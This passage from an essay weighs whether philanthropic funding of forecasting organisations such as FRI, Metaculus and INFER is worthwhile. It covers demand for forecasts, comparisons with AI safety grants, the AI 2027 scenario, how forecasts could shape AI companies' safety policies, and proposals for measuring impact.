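The dispute had begun two years earlier, when Tereick announced Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme. One critic asked whether FRI and Metaculus had any paying clients, arguing that thousands of companies depend on knowing about the future and would pay consultants' rates for useful forecasts. The critic added that most people, told that Vladimir Putin had a 26% chance of losing power within two years, would ask what that meant for Russia, Ukraine or the risk of nuclear war.

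Another commenter replied that executives have little reason to buy good predictions, because they take all the embarrassment if their own forecasts look bad, while most of the gain from better forecasts goes to shareholders. The critic answered that business owners, who would receive the gain, do not seem to be paying for predictions either.

Tereick thought a lack of buyers was some evidence against forecasting but far from conclusive. He pointed out that statistical forecasting is already a large industry in finance, marketing and sport. He thought that making forecasts based on human judgment equally useful might be harder but possible, and that each company might be waiting for someone else to pay for working out how. He also argued that more accurate information should lead to better decisions, and that forecasting grants, at about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, did not need to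 create a huge industry to be worthwhile. His team expected to ask more often than grantmakers in other fields why applicants' projects needed charitable funding.

There is some demand for forecasts. Good Judgment sells them to companies and governments, and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have raised billions of dollars. But much of the trading on those markets is on sport, so their success is stronger evidence that people enjoy betting than that forecasts improve decisions.

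Willingness to pay is a fair test when one buyer gets most of the benefit, as a manufacturer would from a forecast of its own supply chain, but not for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because everyone would benefit from preventing one and no company could charge them for it. The critic's argument is stronger for government agencies, which exist partly to buy things that benefit the public. Open Philanthropy's "seed" funding gave them several years to try INFER at little cost. The platform's closure suggests that no agency valued it enough to keep it going, but this is only moderate evidence because RAND gives no reason for the closure in the archive.

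### Think tanks or AI safety

Rosenberg wanted funders to compare FRI with think tanks and with groups that publish data for general use, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI. The comparison is natural because their benefits, like FRI's, are spread widely and hard to trace. But Rosenberg said he had been disappointed by most attempts to measure think tanks' impact, so matching think tanks would not show that FRI was a good use of money.

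A commenter objected that Rosenberg's reply would contain little without its AI examples, and that FRI should therefore compete for funding with all other AI safety work. Rosenberg broadly agreed. He argued that a portfolio of AI grants should include some money for measurement, because estimates of timelines, risks and the effects of safeguards could make the other grants more effective.

In the 2024 discussion, Eli Lifland argued that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants, and he thought Metaculus and INFER had had underwhelming visible impact per dollar. Ozzie Gooen, who had built forecasting software with LTFF money, replied that AI safety had had more time to mature. Lifland doubted this, because Tetlock had been studying forecasting for decades, while few people worked on AI safety until the mid-to-late 2010s.

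With the Forecasting Fund closed, FRI has to show that another panel is worth more than, for example, a team testing models for dangerous abilities. This is hard to show with general arguments for better information, but easier if the panel answers a question that another AI grantmaker needs to settle.

### Careers and public debate

Rosenberg also included the effects of forecasts on what people work on and believe, citing the *AI 2027* scenario, which inspired popular videos, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which uses forecasts of AI timelines in its advice. A commenter in 2024 guessed that research on AI timelines had shifted more altruistic money in recent years than any other kind of research.

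Excluding these effects would understate what forecasting has done, but many of the best examples did not come from tournaments or panels. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said he was much more excited about such work than about combining many people's quick estimates, because its main value was in new ways of thinking about the problem. Abramovitch's criticism was also mostly of tournaments and prediction markets. A successful scenario is therefore weak support for funding another tournament.

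Forecasts can influence people for better or worse. When a forecast that AGI is near persuades someone to leave medicine for AI safety work, the choice is better only if the forecast was good evidence and the new job does more good. Abramovitch worried that *AI 2027* would discredit warnings about AI if its predictions failed. Lifland considered this a real risk but thought many readers had understood the scenario's uncertainty.

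Smaller projects are easier to justify. Lifland spent 18 hours setting up AI Digest's 2026 survey, and guessed that others had spent between 20 and 60 hours in total. He hoped it would show whether AI was progressing faster than people expected and who predicted it well. He was unsure how much impact the surveys had, and called the decision to run another one borderline. A modest improvement in public debate might justify that much work, but it would not justify a platform that costs millions of dollars.

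### Whether forecasts could make safety policies worse

Misleading forecasts would do harm if they influenced AI companies. One commenter argued that the companies would probably have adopted the same scaling policies without FRI, and that any influence FRI did have might have weakened those policies. Superforecasters in the XPT had given very low estimates of extinction risk, and the commenter worried that a company could use these estimates to justify taking fewer precautions.

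Rosenberg replied that FRI's work in this area had mostly been about AI's effect on biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. That agreement makes the problem the commenter worried about less likely, but both groups can still be wrong. A company that had scheduled its safeguards around the biological study's forecast of when AI would match expert virologists would have been more than five years late.

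A company that tied its safeguards to the ability itself would have avoided the problem. The same study's conditional forecasts support that approach, because they linked the extra risk to what AI could do and not to a date. The later laboratory trial's results favored looser rules, because they left many forecasters less worried. FRI's forecasts could therefore support stricter or looser rules, depending on which study a company used and how. Outsiders cannot tell which effect the forecasts had without the confidential details.

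### How to measure the effect

Eva Vivalt, an economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, suggested that people who work on forecasting could get around the secrecy by pooling the cases they know about and roughly estimating their effects. She could think of interested organisations and governments that together spend more than $100 billion a year, though she expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. She offered to describe cases privately to an outside observer.

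Abramovitch distrusted estimates that multiply a tiny percentage by an enormous sum. Vivalt explained that she wanted to find the share of an organisation's budget that forecasts inform, then ask how far they change that spending, rather than estimate a small chance of a huge effect. Suppose an agency spends $10 billion a year and uses forecasts in programmes that make up 1% of its budget, or $100 million. If forecasts redirect 5% of that money, and each redirected dollar does 20% more good, the gain is worth $1 million a year. The budget share could come from the agency's accounts, but the other two percentages would depend on judgment, often from people who want forecasting to succeed. An independent reviewer would make the estimates more credible.

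Case studies may also miss the main benefit of forecasting. Gooen compared it to accounting, which rarely leads to one large decision but helps an organisation stay on course. When the Founders Pledge employee investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed treated accurate forecasts as a side effect and cared more about the process, which makes people write precise questions, expose disagreements and update their views as events unfold. INFER's workshops may have helped analysts in this way even if nobody acted on the probabilities.

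A randomised trial could detect such benefits. Researchers could give forecasts, or training in the whole process, to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials or grantmakers, then compare the two halves' decisions. Vivalt said in 2026 that she knew of no completed trial of this kind and was working on one.
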